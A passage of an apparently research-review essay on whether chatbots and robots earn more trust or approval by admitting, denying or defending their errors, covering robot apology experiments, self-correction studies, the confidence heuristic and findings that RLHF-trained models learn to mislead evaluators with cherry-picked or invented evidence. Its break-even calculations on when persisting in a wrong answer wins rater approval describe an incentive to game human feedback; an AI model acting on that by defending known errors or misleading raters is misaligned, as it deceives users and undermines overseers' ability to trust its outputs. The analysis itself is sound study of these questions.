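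Judgments also depend on what made the person back down. John and colleagues tested this in an additional experiment, in which 645 observers judged someone answering whether capital punishment deters crime. One version presented this as a question of fact, and the person then learned of a study that contradicted their answer. The other asked for a personal opinion, and the person learned only that another participant had given the opposite answer. The observers rated the person from 1 to 7.

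| | Backed down | Did not back down |
|---|---|---|
| Good judgement, contradicted by a study | 4.72 | 3.81 |
| Good judgement, contradicted by another person's opinion | 3.74 | 4.60 |
| Likeability, contradicted by a study | 4.32 | 4.01 |
| Likeability, contradicted by another person's opinion | 4.03 | 4.40 |

People saw the same change of mind as sensible when it followed evidence and weak when it followed mere disagreement. Likeability, probably the closest of these measures to approval, reversed in the same way, but by less. The experiment changed the framing of the question and the type of challenge together, so it can't separate their effects. But a user who writes "that doesn't sound right" has given the chatbot an opinion without evidence. A rater who can't check the answer may see a concession as caving in, unless the chatbot explains why the user is right.

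A person can also admit an error before anyone challenges it. This might earn extra credit for candour, but it also tells more people about the error. The studies of researchers and news outlets suggest that the overall effect can be good or bad. The researchers promised to reform, which may have helped them. None of these studies compares a voluntary admission with the same admission when forced, so they don't show how much a chatbot loses by waiting for the user to object.

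Finally, participants in these studies rated different qualities. The accountant's apology made her seem more honest but did little to make her seem more competent. Backing down in response to evidence made people look more intelligent but less confident. In the capital punishment experiment, backing down lowered perceived confidence from 5.65 to 3.17, whether the challenge was a study or an opinion. Fuoli et al., who study how companies respond to accusations, note a similar split between crisis communication research, which has generally regarded apology as the best strategy, and experiments on trust between people, which favour denial when the accusation is of deliberate abuse for personal gain.

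The task may affect how much each impression counts towards people's approval of a chatbot's reply. Someone checking a tax calculation might reward the judgement shown by a correction, as the participants hiring an engineer did, while someone who wants encouragement before a job interview might care more about how sure the chatbot sounds.

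## When a machine's error is visible, does apology or denial cost it more trust?

People who know that someone has made a mistake through ignorance tend to prefer an admission to a denial. Researchers have tested whether the same is true of machines in experiments where a robot or an AI system makes an error in front of the participant and then apologises, denies it or says nothing.

Nearly all participants in these experiments know about the error, so the results can show how much credit a machine gains by admitting an obvious mistake or loses by denying one. Most of the experiments measure trust rather than approval, and the machine never offers a corrected answer.

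### A robot that breaks a promise

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don’t Believe You*, had 82 people play a tablet game against Echo, a small humanoid robot. The players scored points by shooting asteroids over ten one-minute rounds. Occasionally a player received a power-up that could either earn points for every asteroid on the screen or freeze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Before the third round Echo promised not to freeze the participant's spaceship, but it did so during that round.

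For half of the participants, Echo made immobilizing them look like an accident, saying, "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" (a competence violation). For the other half, it made it look deliberate, saying, "Yes! You're immobilized!" (an integrity violation). When the round ended, Echo either apologised or denied what it had done. After the supposed accident, the apology began, "I'm so sorry I immobilized you. I pushed the wrong button," and the denial began, "I didn't push the button to immobilize you. It wasn't my fault."

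In the next round, the participants got a power-up of their own and could freeze Echo in revenge. This was usually a poor move, since it earned about 58 points on average, while shooting the asteroids earned about 90. Many who froze Echo said afterwards that they had wanted to retaliate. The table shows the share who did so at this first opportunity.

| | Echo apologised | Echo denied it |
|---|---|---|
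| Apparent accident | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| Apparently deliberate | 30.0% | 60.0% |

Denial roughly doubled the rate of revenge in both rows. The overall difference (43.9% after a denial, 22.0% after an apology) is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference after the accident might be, because six of 21 people took revenge after a denial and three of 21 after an apology.

The participants also filled in a trust questionnaire after the game. When the offence looked like an accident, they trusted Echo more if it apologised (3.54 out of 7) than if it denied everything (2.73). When it looked deliberate, they trusted Echo slightly more after a denial, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with job candidates, though this study firmly supports only the competence half of it.

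Participants took revenge far more often on the robot that gloated and then denied it than on any other version, yet they didn't report trusting it less. Sebo and colleagues suggest that revenge was a gut reaction and that the questionnaire, several rounds later, recorded a calmer judgment. A thumbs-down clicked straight after a chatbot's reply is probably closer to the gut reaction. If so, questionnaires completed at the end of a session may underestimate how much a denial annoys people at the time.

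After the deliberate offence, participants agreed more strongly that Echo had lied to them when it gloated and apologised (6.50 out of 7) than when it gloated and denied the offence (5.05), although the denial was itself a lie. In its apology, Echo admitted that it had promised not to freeze them, which may have reminded participants of the broken promise.

Other research on admitting deliberate acts is mixed. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) notes that in some experiments denial worked better after integrity violations and apology worked better after failures of ability, while other experiments found the opposite. *Sorry, It Was My Fault* (Zhang, 2021) cites two studies of people and companies, one with eBay buyers and one about a privacy breach, in which apology worked better than denial whatever the type of violation.

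Kox and colleagues sent participants on a simulated military mission with a partner that failed to warn them of a hazard. The partner explained either that it had missed the threat or that it had knowingly taken the faster, riskier route. Admitting the oversight repaired trust in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while admitting the choice repaired trust only in its ability. The results were the same whether the partner was a virtual human or a robot, which is some reason to think that research on how people judge each other's admissions also applies to machines. However, this experiment didn't include a denial.

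A chatbot that names Sydney as the capital of Australia looks ignorant, so Echo's accident is the better comparison. But Echo's offence was still something it did to the participant, while the next experiment is about wrong answers.

### An AI that can't recognise a rectangle

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, showed 300 people a series of pictures and asked them to judge whether an AI had identified each one correctly. Half saw shapes and half saw animals. Both sets mixed familiar pictures (a rectangle, a dog) with unfamiliar ones, which included invented shapes with names like "Scleratice" and animals such as the markhor and the perentie. Participants received no feedback.

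The AI was really a script, which allowed the researchers to control its mistakes. It got 80% of the first ten pictures right, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Participants rated their trust in it after each block. Between the second and third blocks, they saw one of four messages or no message at all:

- an apology, which expressed regret
- a denial, which rejected any blame
- a promise to do better
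- an announcement that the AI's underlying model had been updated

Each message also acknowledged that the participant's trust had fallen and ended with the hope that they could trust the AI again. Thirty people saw each version in each task.

The errors on familiar pictures were visible. Participants correctly judged the AI's answers 99.7% of the time for familiar shapes and 90.4% of the time for familiar animals. On unfamiliar pictures, they did no better than guessing.

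At the end, participants who had seen the apology trusted the AI more than those who had seen the denial. Adjusted for earlier trust, the difference was 0.554 points on a seven-point scale for shapes and 0.596 for animals, both statistically significant. The model update did best, leaving trust higher than it had been before the errors.

Pareek and colleagues describe apology as effective and say that denial backfired. Fully supporting either claim requires comparing the message with silence, but the only contrast they report for apology is with denial. Subtraction gives the missing comparisons. For shapes, for example, the model update scored 0.711 above silence and 0.948 above denial, so denial must have scored 0.237 below silence. The table shows the difference between each message and silence, in points of trust.

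| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The standard error of the reported comparisons is about 0.18 for shapes and 0.19 for animals. A difference generally has to be about twice its standard error to be distinguishable from chance, and larger still when researchers make several comparisons. Neither apology's advantage over silence nor denial's disadvantage is that large in either task. The directions are the same in both tasks, though, and on average silence falls almost exactly halfway between apology and denial, about 0.29 points from each. Apology probably helped a little and denial probably hurt a little, but the experiment firmly establishes only that apology did better than denial.

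The participants' comments help explain the difference. Some said the AI seemed to regret its mistakes, but others found an apology from a machine meaningless. One participant who saw the denial had watched the AI make errors and thought its claim to be accurate made it look deceptive. Another asked who was to blame if the AI wasn't.

The AI's accuracy then returned to 80%, whatever message it had given. This may have made the apology more convincing than it would have been from a chatbot that keeps making mistakes. One participant forgave the AI after it apologised but lost trust again when it misidentified a cow. The success of the model update is also hard to transfer to chatbots, because a chatbot can't honestly claim mid-conversation that somebody has just improved it.

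The message also followed ten mostly wrong answers, and nobody had objected to any of them. A user who challenges a chatbot usually disputes one answer and wants to know whether it is right. The denial in this experiment was a general claim to be accurate, with no argument for any particular answer. People might react differently to a chatbot that defends one answer with reasons.

### Does apologising work better than saying nothing?

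Silence is a useful baseline for comparing apology and denial, even though a chatbot can rarely stay silent when a user objects. If apology does better than denial only because denial offends users, admitting the error may itself earn little trust, and a bland reply that neither admits nor denies it might do as well.

Earlier robot experiments don't settle this. In *Having the Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) counted seven that tested apologies. Apologies repaired trust in three, failed to repair it in three, and reduced it in one, by Cameron et al. There, the apology lowered people's opinion of the robot's performance without changing their opinion of its integrity, as one would expect if admitting a failure mainly draws attention to it. Results from the three experiments on denial were just as divided.

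More recent work leans towards apology. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on how robots should recover from failures, summarises experiments in which apologies that accepted blame did better than denials, and denial sometimes did worse than no repair. Zhang compared two kinds of apology with denial and silence in 743 observations of three kinds of technical failure. The type of failure and the robot's response both affected trust, but theories about how people assign blame explained only part of the results.

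### What happens after repeated errors?

Esterwood and Robert also ran an experiment of their own, in a virtual warehouse. A robot fetched ten boxes, and the participant checked each box's serial number against the one on a monitor. The robot brought the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth attempts. After each mistake it either stayed silent or gave one of these messages:

- apology: "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time."
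- denial: "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong."
- explanation: "I see, that was the wrong serial number."
- promise: "I'll do better next time and get the right box."

The apology and the explanation both concede the error, but only the apology includes "sorry". The denial persists in the error and contradicts a number on the participant's own screen. If denying a visible error reliably destroyed trust, the effect would probably show up here.

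The choice of message made no statistically significant difference to how much trust people lost after the first, second or third error, though the result after the first error was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.063). The errors clearly mattered, since a robot that made them and stayed silent lost about one point more trust each time than a robot that made none. But only 20 people heard each message, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between apology and denial.

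After the second error, promises worked better on participants who liked the idea of working with robots, and denials worked better on those who didn't. Esterwood and Robert suggest that denial may work better than apology among people with a poor opinion of robots. The evidence for this is thin, because the effect of attitude on denials differed significantly from its effect on promises but not from its effect on apologies, and the difference appeared after only one of the three errors.

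The two researchers then tested the same four strategies on 240 people, again with three errors. According to *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!*, the University of Michigan's summary of the results, no strategy fully restored the robot's trustworthiness after the third mistake. One strategy could still have repaired more of the damage than another. *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that the errors came so close together that trust may not have had time to recover between them.

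A robot's apology also had a limited effect in a more recent experiment with construction-style tasks, reported in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025). The apology improved how people felt about the interaction but only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable. Just two errors made them less willing to give it more work. This suggests that a user might like a chatbot's concession and still stop relying on its answers.

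A 400-person version of the warehouse experiment examined why people respond differently to the same message. Before the task, participants rated how far they thought the robot could have feelings and how far it could plan and act on purpose. Depending on the group, the robot then apologised, promised to do better, denied each mistake or said nothing. Another group worked with a robot that made no mistakes. Apologies and denials both worked better on people who thought the robot could have feelings, but how far people thought it could plan and act on purpose made no difference.

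The researchers suggest that people find a robot more sincere when they think it has feelings, which makes both its regret and its denials easier to believe. Apologies and denials continued to work after several errors among the people who attributed the most feeling to it. Participants could check the serial number for themselves, yet some still gave the robot the benefit of the doubt, which counts against the idea that denial always fails once people can see the mistake.

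### A denial that kept people's trust

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest result in favour of denial. Participants imagined working in a hospital where robots delivered medicine to patients. In each of 60 trials, they either sent a robot on its own or steered it by remote control while doing a counting task. Robots working alone failed a quarter of the time. After each failure, an administrator reported it and the robot responded with a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial.

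The researchers used a statistical model to infer from people's choices whether their trust was high or low in each trial. People with high trust almost always sent the robot alone, and people with low trust did so about half the time. The table shows the model's predictions of how trust would change after a failure.

| Robot's message | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
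|---|---|---|
| Denial | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

Denial was best at preserving existing trust, and the apology was worst. Once trust was low, denial did not restore it at all, but a long explanation of what had gone wrong and how staff had fixed it sometimes did.

These estimates come from only 16 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Each trial also introduced a robot with a new name, so participants never saw the same robot make excuses repeatedly, which probably made denial more effective.

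The content of the denial may matter more than the size of the sample. In one version the robot said, "I didn't make a mistake. No one was there to get the delivery." It accepted that the delivery had failed and denied only that it was at fault. Participants knew about the failure but couldn't check the excuse. A chatbot makes a similar concession if it withdraws "Sydney" but blames an out-of-date source, whereas one that insists on "Sydney" is denying that anything went wrong.

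Even for excuses, the results conflict. *Who's Sorry Now* cites earlier work in which a machine kept more trust by accepting responsibility, for instance by reporting a fault in one of its own modules, than by shifting the blame.

In the hospital task, participants didn't benefit from continuing to trust the robot. A successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100, so with a 75% success rate, sending the robot alone earned an average of 12.5 points. Steering it by hand always earned 30. Participants who still trusted the robot after a denial and kept relying on it would therefore have scored more by steering, unless steering hurt their performance on the counting task. Mangalindan and colleagues recommend denial only when the robot isn't at fault.

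### From visible errors to hidden ones

When the error is plain, denial does worse than apology fairly often, but not every time. Apology did clearly better in both of Pareek's tasks and in the trust ratings after Echo's accident. The 100-person warehouse experiment found no clear difference. In the hospital experiment, the robot's denial preserved trust better than an apology, but nobody could check that denial. In these experiments, no denial that people could see was false clearly did better than an apology.

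Pareek's results also provide a rough check on the invented numbers in the break-even calculation. Trust fell by about 0.72 points when the AI's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20%. If trust changes in proportion to accuracy, it would differ by about 1.2 points between an AI that is always wrong and one that is always right. Apology and denial each differed from silence by about 0.29 points, or 0.24 of that range. The credit for candour (c) and the penalty for defending a known error (d) would then both be 0.24, which is close to the invented 0.2 for c but below the invented 0.4 for d.

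The conversion is very crude. It treats trust in a system over many pictures as if it were approval of one reply, and it relies on two differences from silence that could each be due to chance. But the estimates show how much still depends on b, the uninformed raters' belief that a defended answer is right. With no replacement answer and b at 0.6, persistence earns more approval if fewer than about 43% of raters know that the answer is wrong. That threshold rises to about 54% if b is 0.8 and falls to about 11% if b is 0.3.

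Experiments with visible errors can't be used to estimate b. Participants in Pareek's experiment disliked the denial because they had seen the mistakes themselves. An annotator who doesn't know that Canberra is the capital of Australia won't notice a mistake when a chatbot defends "Sydney".

In Pareek's study, participants couldn't check the AI's names for unfamiliar shapes and animals, but they were more likely to accept one if the AI had just identified a familiar picture correctly. The odds were about 1.6 times as high as after a visible mistake. A user who has caught a chatbot in an obvious error may therefore be harder to reassure about a hidden one. But the study compared apology and denial using overall trust ratings, so it doesn't show whether either message made people more willing to accept a wrong name for an animal they had never seen.

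## What kind of concession do people judge favourably?

People who catch a machine in an obvious mistake usually prefer an apology to a denial, but a chatbot can concede in many ways. It can admit the mistake before or after someone objects, explain it or only apologise, blame itself or its makers, and respond with or without the right answer. Researchers have compared several of these options with one another, but rarely with a chatbot that defends its answer.

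### When a chatbot corrects itself

Sen and Lee had people chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a chatbot designed to be friendly. Drew made small talk about things like favourite dishes, then repeated a common health myth, such as "spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron". Participants rated how strongly they believed it. After more small talk, they learned the truth from one of three sources: Drew itself, a web page, or Dr. Kerry, a second chatbot playing an expert. The table shows how they rated Drew afterwards and how much their belief in the myth fell, all on seven-point scales.

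| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

The three corrections changed people's minds about equally well, but people thought better of Drew when it had corrected itself. Some took the self-correction as a sign of honesty. In the Dr. Kerry group, one participant decided that Drew had only been friendly to cover up its lies. This person had come to see Drew's error, which was a competence violation, as an integrity violation.

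Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction was the only method that left Drew's credibility undamaged, but their experiment can't show this because nobody rated Drew's trustworthiness before the error and no group talked to a version of Drew that made no mistakes. A score of 5.59 might be as high as Drew would have got without the error, or much lower. Sen and Lee also mention that some people in the self-correction group didn't fully regain their trust. The safer conclusion is that Drew lost less credibility by correcting itself than by having someone else do it.

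Sen and Lee recruited 120 people, 40 for each group, but their tests cover only 102, and the main text doesn't explain why. The correlations they report fit groups of 33 (Drew), 33 (Dr. Kerry) and 36 (web page), so the losses were probably spread fairly evenly. But the evidence for differences in trustworthiness and expertise is only moderate (p-values between 0.02 and 0.04), so including a few missing participants who disliked Drew could have changed the result.

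I would worry more about another explanation, if the ratings of Dr. Kerry are anything to go by.

Participants gave her 5.59 for expertise, almost the same score Drew got when it made the correction. People may simply have thought well of whichever chatbot gave them accurate, well-argued information. An experiment in which Drew corrected somebody else's mistake could test this.

The experiment also compares owning up to a mistake with being found out, because every participant eventually learned the truth. A fourth group that never heard a correction might have rated Drew highest of all. News outlets that correct a story also risk being judged less favourably than if they had left the error uncorrected.

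Drew's small talk may have helped its correction persuade people. In the group where Drew corrected itself, people who had told it more about themselves changed their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.38). The other two groups showed almost no such relationship. But this result concerns what people believed rather than how they judged Drew, and people who open up to a chatbot may differ from others in many ways.

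According to Sen and Lee, Bluvstein and colleagues (2024) found that agents who corrected their own typing errors seemed more humanlike and more capable than agents who made none. This resembles the pratfall effect, in which a small blunder makes a person more attractive to others. Similarly, one of Drew's users said that a little misinformation made the chatbot feel more real. But the benefit of correcting typos may not carry over to wrong answers, because a typo reveals almost nothing about what the writer knows. Someone who corrects "Sydney" to "Canberra" shows care, like someone who fixes "Canbera", but also reveals a gap in their knowledge.

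### Explaining, sympathising or just saying sorry

Once a user has complained, the chatbot has to decide what to say besides the correct answer. *Who's Sorry Now* tested this with 162 participants, who read three conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, the chatbot got the time of a reservation wrong. In another it cited a research paper that didn't exist, and in the third it suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who had said she liked problem solving and teamwork. Alice objected each time, and participants chose between two apologies. For the reservation, the apologies began as follows:

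- rote: "I'm sorry."
- explanatory: "I'm sorry. It looks like I didn't account for the time zone difference"
- empathic: "I'm so sorry. I realize this mix-up might have caused some confusion"

Each apology came with the same correct time. Participants clearly preferred the explanatory apology to the other two, and the empathic one to the rote one. Across the three conversations, about half of those who chose explanatory apologies said they appreciated the explanation.

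In the careers conversation, by contrast, the most popular apology was the empathic one, which acknowledged that biased recommendations can unfairly limit people's choices. The explanatory apology attributed the chatbot's assumption to stereotypes in its training data, which some participants saw as an excuse. In each conversation, some participants preferred the rote apology. Of those who did, 61% liked it for being short and direct, and the most common complaint about the other two was that they contained unnecessary information.

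A chatbot that has named Sydney as the capital of Australia is much like the one that got the reservation wrong. People would probably judge it more favourably if it said that it had confused the largest city with the capital, if that was the reason, than if it sympathised with the user's inconvenience.

Other studies find a smaller advantage for explanations, or one that depends on the measure. TU Dortmund, a German university, describes an online experiment in which 261 people used conversational AI agents with a simulated failure. Humanlike responses and explanations restored reported trust about equally, but explanations led to more continued use. Esterwood and Robert cite an experiment by Natarajan et al. in which apologies and explanations repaired trust equally well after a robot gave bad advice. A user choosing between two replies may therefore prefer the one with an explanation without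 trusting the chatbot more because of it.

Participants showed no clear preference for any of the apologies for the fabricated citation. They were also less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after this error than after the wrong reservation time. One participant thought that mixing up a time zone was quite different from making up an article. This fits the suggestion that an invented source looks more like a lie than a gap in knowledge. However, *Who's Sorry Now* can't show whether people judge a chatbot more harshly for admitting a fabrication than for denying it, because the chatbot admitted it in every version.

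Two features of the design probably made all the apologies look better than they would in practice. Alice replied to each one by agreeing with the new answer and thanking the chatbot, so participants knew that the problem was solved. They also had no option without an apology, so someone who wanted only the right time had to choose the rote version. A chatbot that insisted on its mistake appeared once, but only as an attention check, and the paper doesn't report how participants judged it.

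### Who should take the blame?

An explanation usually assigns blame, and the evidence is divided on where a machine should place it. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (Mahmood, Fung and colleagues, 2022), 37 people ordered items through five simulated voice assistants. Each assistant confused two things with the same name, such as a hair bow and an archery bow. When the participant pointed out the mistake, the assistant said "Let's try that again" and found the right item.

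One assistant said nothing more. The other four apologised, in either a serious or a joking tone, and either took the blame or blamed someone else. Of the two serious assistants, one took the blame, explaining that it sometimes had trouble with words that sound alike, and the other said that its engineers must have made an error in the previous night's update. The table shows average ratings out of five.

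| Apology | Admitted the mistake as its own | Likeability |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, took the blame | 4.57 | 4.26 |
| Joking, took the blame | 3.81 | 3.68 |
| Serious, blamed the engineers | 2.16 | 3.60 |
| Joking, blamed the engineers | 1.92 | 3.49 |
| None | 2.54 | 3.81 |

People liked the serious assistant that took the blame better than any other, including the one that didn't apologise. The other three apologies scored slightly lower than no apology, though those differences could be due to chance. However, people were clearly less willing to use the assistant that seriously blamed the engineers again (3.24) than the one that simply fixed the order (3.81).

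The experiment was small, and most of the participants were young women. The assistants that took the blame also gave a plausible account of the mistake, while the others offered a guess about a software update that had no obvious connection with bows. Participants may have been reacting to the poor explanation as much as to the blame-shifting.

A more recent pair of experiments reportedly reached the opposite conclusion. OwnYourAI, a consulting firm, summarises them in *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, which has the same title as the original research article. People received advice from an AI or a human expert on an objective task (estimating weights) or a subjective one (scoring attractiveness). The adviser gave accurate estimates, made a large error, and then either said nothing or offered one of three apologies. The simple apology gave no reason, another admitted a limitation of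 the tool, and the third blamed outside information, for instance by saying that the AI had not received similar images.

The researchers measured reliance by the weight people gave to the advice, which is usually how far they move from their own estimate towards the adviser's, as a share of the gap between the two. According to the summary, reliance fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human expert, even though both apologised. A simple apology from the AI didn't significantly repair reliance or confidence in its advice. On the objective task, blaming outside information repaired reliance better than admitting a limitation.

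One proposed reason is that people think of a machine's ability as fixed. They may expect a machine that admits a weakness to repeat the error, whereas a person can work on the weakness. This would also fit the success of the model-update message in Pareek and colleagues' experiment, since an update gives people reason to think the machine's ability has changed.

The two sets of results may not conflict as much as they seem to. Mahmood and colleagues found that taking the blame most clearly benefited likeability and perceived intelligence, whereas the advice experiments found that blaming an outside cause benefited reliance. A user can like a chatbot for admitting a weakness and sensibly rely on it less as a result. The excuses also differed. If an AI made a mistake because it had never received similar images, its advice about familiar images may still be good, whereas a careless software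 update could have affected any of its advice.

How human the machine seems may also matter. Mahmood and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Song in which humanlike agents did better by accepting full responsibility and machine-like agents did better by partly blaming something external. The voice assistants spoke in the first person with a female voice, while a tool that estimates weights is easier to think of as a machine. Chatbots talk more like the voice assistants, which favours accepting full responsibility. But about two-thirds of participants in *Who's Sorry Now* stressed that chatbots lack human qualities such as emotions or consciousness, so users may not treat them as humanlike.

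For now, the evidence that people like an assistant more when it takes the blame is somewhat stronger than the evidence for blaming outside causes, which concerns reliance. The first comes from a small experiment with full results, while OwnYourAI, which sells advice on designing AI apologies, gives few of the figures behind the second. Blaming an outside cause is also honest only if that cause was responsible for the error.

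### How much of the credit belongs to the correct answer?

The assistant that didn't apologise gave participants the right item, but they mostly didn't see it as admitting a mistake. The assistant with the best apology made the same correction and also admitted the mistake. The difference in likeability between the two is therefore a rough estimate of the credit for candour (c in the break-even calculation), separate from the credit for a replacement answer (v).

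That difference was 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Correcting itself gave Drew an advantage of about 0.13 in trustworthiness on the 0-to-1 scale, though some of that may be credit for showing that it knew the facts. Both figures are below the invented value of 0.2 for c. If c is 0.11 and the other values stay the same, a chatbot with no replacement answer earns more approval by persisting when fewer than 49% of raters know about the error, up from 40%. A badly worded apology could make c slightly negative.

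None of these experiments compares the same admission with and without a correct replacement. Drew supplied the facts about spinach, Alice got the right reservation time, and the voice assistants found the right bow. People may have liked these concessions largely because they solved the user's problem.

Two robot experiments that Mahmood and colleagues describe come closer to separating an apology from a remedy. In one, a robot that identified its mistake and promised to fix it seemed more capable than a robot that only apologised, but people liked the apologetic robot more and were more willing to use it. In the other, a robot brought the wrong drink. An apology improved trust and people's willingness to return more than a free drink did, but the free drink left them more satisfied with the service. So a remedy and an apology may improve different ratings. But neither a promise to fix something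 nor a free drink is the same as a correct answer, and these results don't give a value for v.

They also don't cover a chatbot that replaces one wrong answer with another. A user who knows the capital of Australia would probably be more annoyed by "Sorry, it's Melbourne" than by "Sorry, I don't know", because they would notice another error. A user who doesn't know might be just as pleased with Melbourne as with Canberra. An experiment could test this by keeping the admission the same and varying whether the chatbot then gives a right answer, a wrong answer or none.

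### Owning up before the user objects

Drew admitted its error without prompting, whereas the voice assistants and Alice's chatbot admitted theirs in response to a complaint. None of these studies compared unprompted and prompted admissions after the same error. Drew's scores can't show which kind people judge more favourably, because the experiments used different errors, scales and kinds of conversation.

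Observers in John and colleagues' capital punishment experiment disliked it when someone gave in to mere disagreement, and nobody can mistake an unprompted correction for that.

On the other hand, a chatbot that volunteers a correction has more approval to lose, because the user had no particular reason to doubt its answer. Suppose nobody knows the answer is wrong and users are 80% confident in it until someone objects. The chatbot then gets an approval of 0.8 by saying nothing. If a replacement answer gets 0.3, candour has to add 0.5 for a voluntary correction to match that. After an objection, users might be only 60% confident in a defended answer, as in the original calculation, so candour has to add only 0.3. Both figures are well above the estimates of 0.11 and 0.13.

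If only immediate ratings mattered, there would be little reason, on these numbers, for a chatbot to admit a hidden error when challenged, and even less for it to volunteer one. There is more reason to admit the error if users are likely to discover it anyway. In two of Sen and Lee's groups, Drew did not disclose its mistake. When another source revealed the mistake, Drew's trustworthiness rating was about 0.8 points lower than when it had admitted the mistake itself.

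## Does confident insistence win over raters who cannot check the answer?

When people can't check an answer, a confident and well-argued reply tends to convince them even if it is wrong. They become more sceptical once they learn about a source's mistakes, but chatbot users often have no way to discover those mistakes. Most of the evidence concerns first answers, or chatbots that researchers told to argue for one side, so it applies only indirectly to a chatbot that keeps its answer after an objection.

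### Why people take confidence for knowledge

Psychologists use the term *confidence heuristic* for the habit of treating a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone tested it in 2004 by asking people to compare two invented financial advisers, who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser gave moderate estimates, while the other's were more extreme than their accuracy justified. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that this adviser knew more.

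Trusting confident answers works well when confident people are usually right. People who know the capital of Australia usually say "Canberra" without hesitating, and those who don't tend to sound unsure. But a chatbot can say "Sydney" just as fluently as "Canberra", so its tone may reveal little about whether it is right.

Confidence can also make someone less credible. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues had people judge witnesses in an imaginary court case. Before participants learned of any errors, they found confident witnesses more credible than hesitant ones. An error, once known, hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been sure of it, so a less confident witness could then seem more credible than a more confident one.

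The two findings fit together if listeners care about *calibration*, meaning how well a source's confidence matches its accuracy. Without a track record, they assume a confident speaker has good reason to be confident. A confident mistake undermines that assumption, while a hesitant one suggests the speaker knows how limited their knowledge is. If so, insisting on "Sydney" should work only on people who don't know the answer.

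### How confident errors get past raters

Paid raters also seem to rely on the confidence heuristic. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers looked for errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers checked a sample to estimate the true error rates.

The crowdworkers underestimated how often the outputs contained factual errors, especially when the text sounded assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious text than in text with the models' normal tone, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious text.

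Other annotators gave more assertive outputs higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68). This doesn't prove that tone raised the scores, because better answers may also sound more assertive. Outputs with the cautious instruction got the lowest ratings, but that instruction also raised the models' refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. In a separate test, a refusal lowered an output's quality score more than any other fault, and much more than a factual error did. A chatbot that says "I was wrong, I don't know" also leaves the user without an answer, so raters might mark it down for the same reason.

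*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's errors harder to catch. It compared the outputs of small models, with about seven billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as training with a reward model is usually called.

In a reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument for that choice. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments. The table shows the results. It includes two versions of the reading task because the researchers trained one model on evaluations of similar answers and another on general preferences between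 chatbot replies.

| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Rise in wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on similar evaluations | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 18.3 points |

Approval, meaning that the evaluator judged the output correct, rose in all three cases, while the models' accuracy barely improved. In the first reading task, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

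The last column is especially relevant to persistence because Wen and colleagues calculated it only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The reading task had only two possible answers, so the model must have chosen the same wrong one both times. Evaluators were therefore judging two defences of the same error, and they accepted the trained model's defence about 24 percentage points more often. The trained model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to make consistent but untrue arguments.

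These models are now old, but newer ones can also argue convincingly for wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with a response written by GPT-4o but attributed to a fictional system called Theta. (This Kim is not the one behind the tax accountant experiments.) Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses included an explanation, links to sources or both, and participants could open the links but not search the web themselves.

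When responses had no links, participants agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers that came alone and 82.8% of those that came with an explanation. Agreement was high partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations had a much larger effect on how participants rated the justification for a wrong answer. On a seven-point scale, the rating was 2.81 without an explanation and 5.51 with one. Right answers with an explanation scored almost the same, at 5.52.

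Participants did notice some bad explanations. One response claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Links also reduced agreement with unexplained wrong answers, to 68.2%. A rater who doesn't know the answer can therefore still catch an error if the defence contradicts itself or points to better information. But when a chatbot defends "Sydney" as Australia's capital by saying that it is the country's largest city, the supporting fact is true and the defence doesn't contradict itself.

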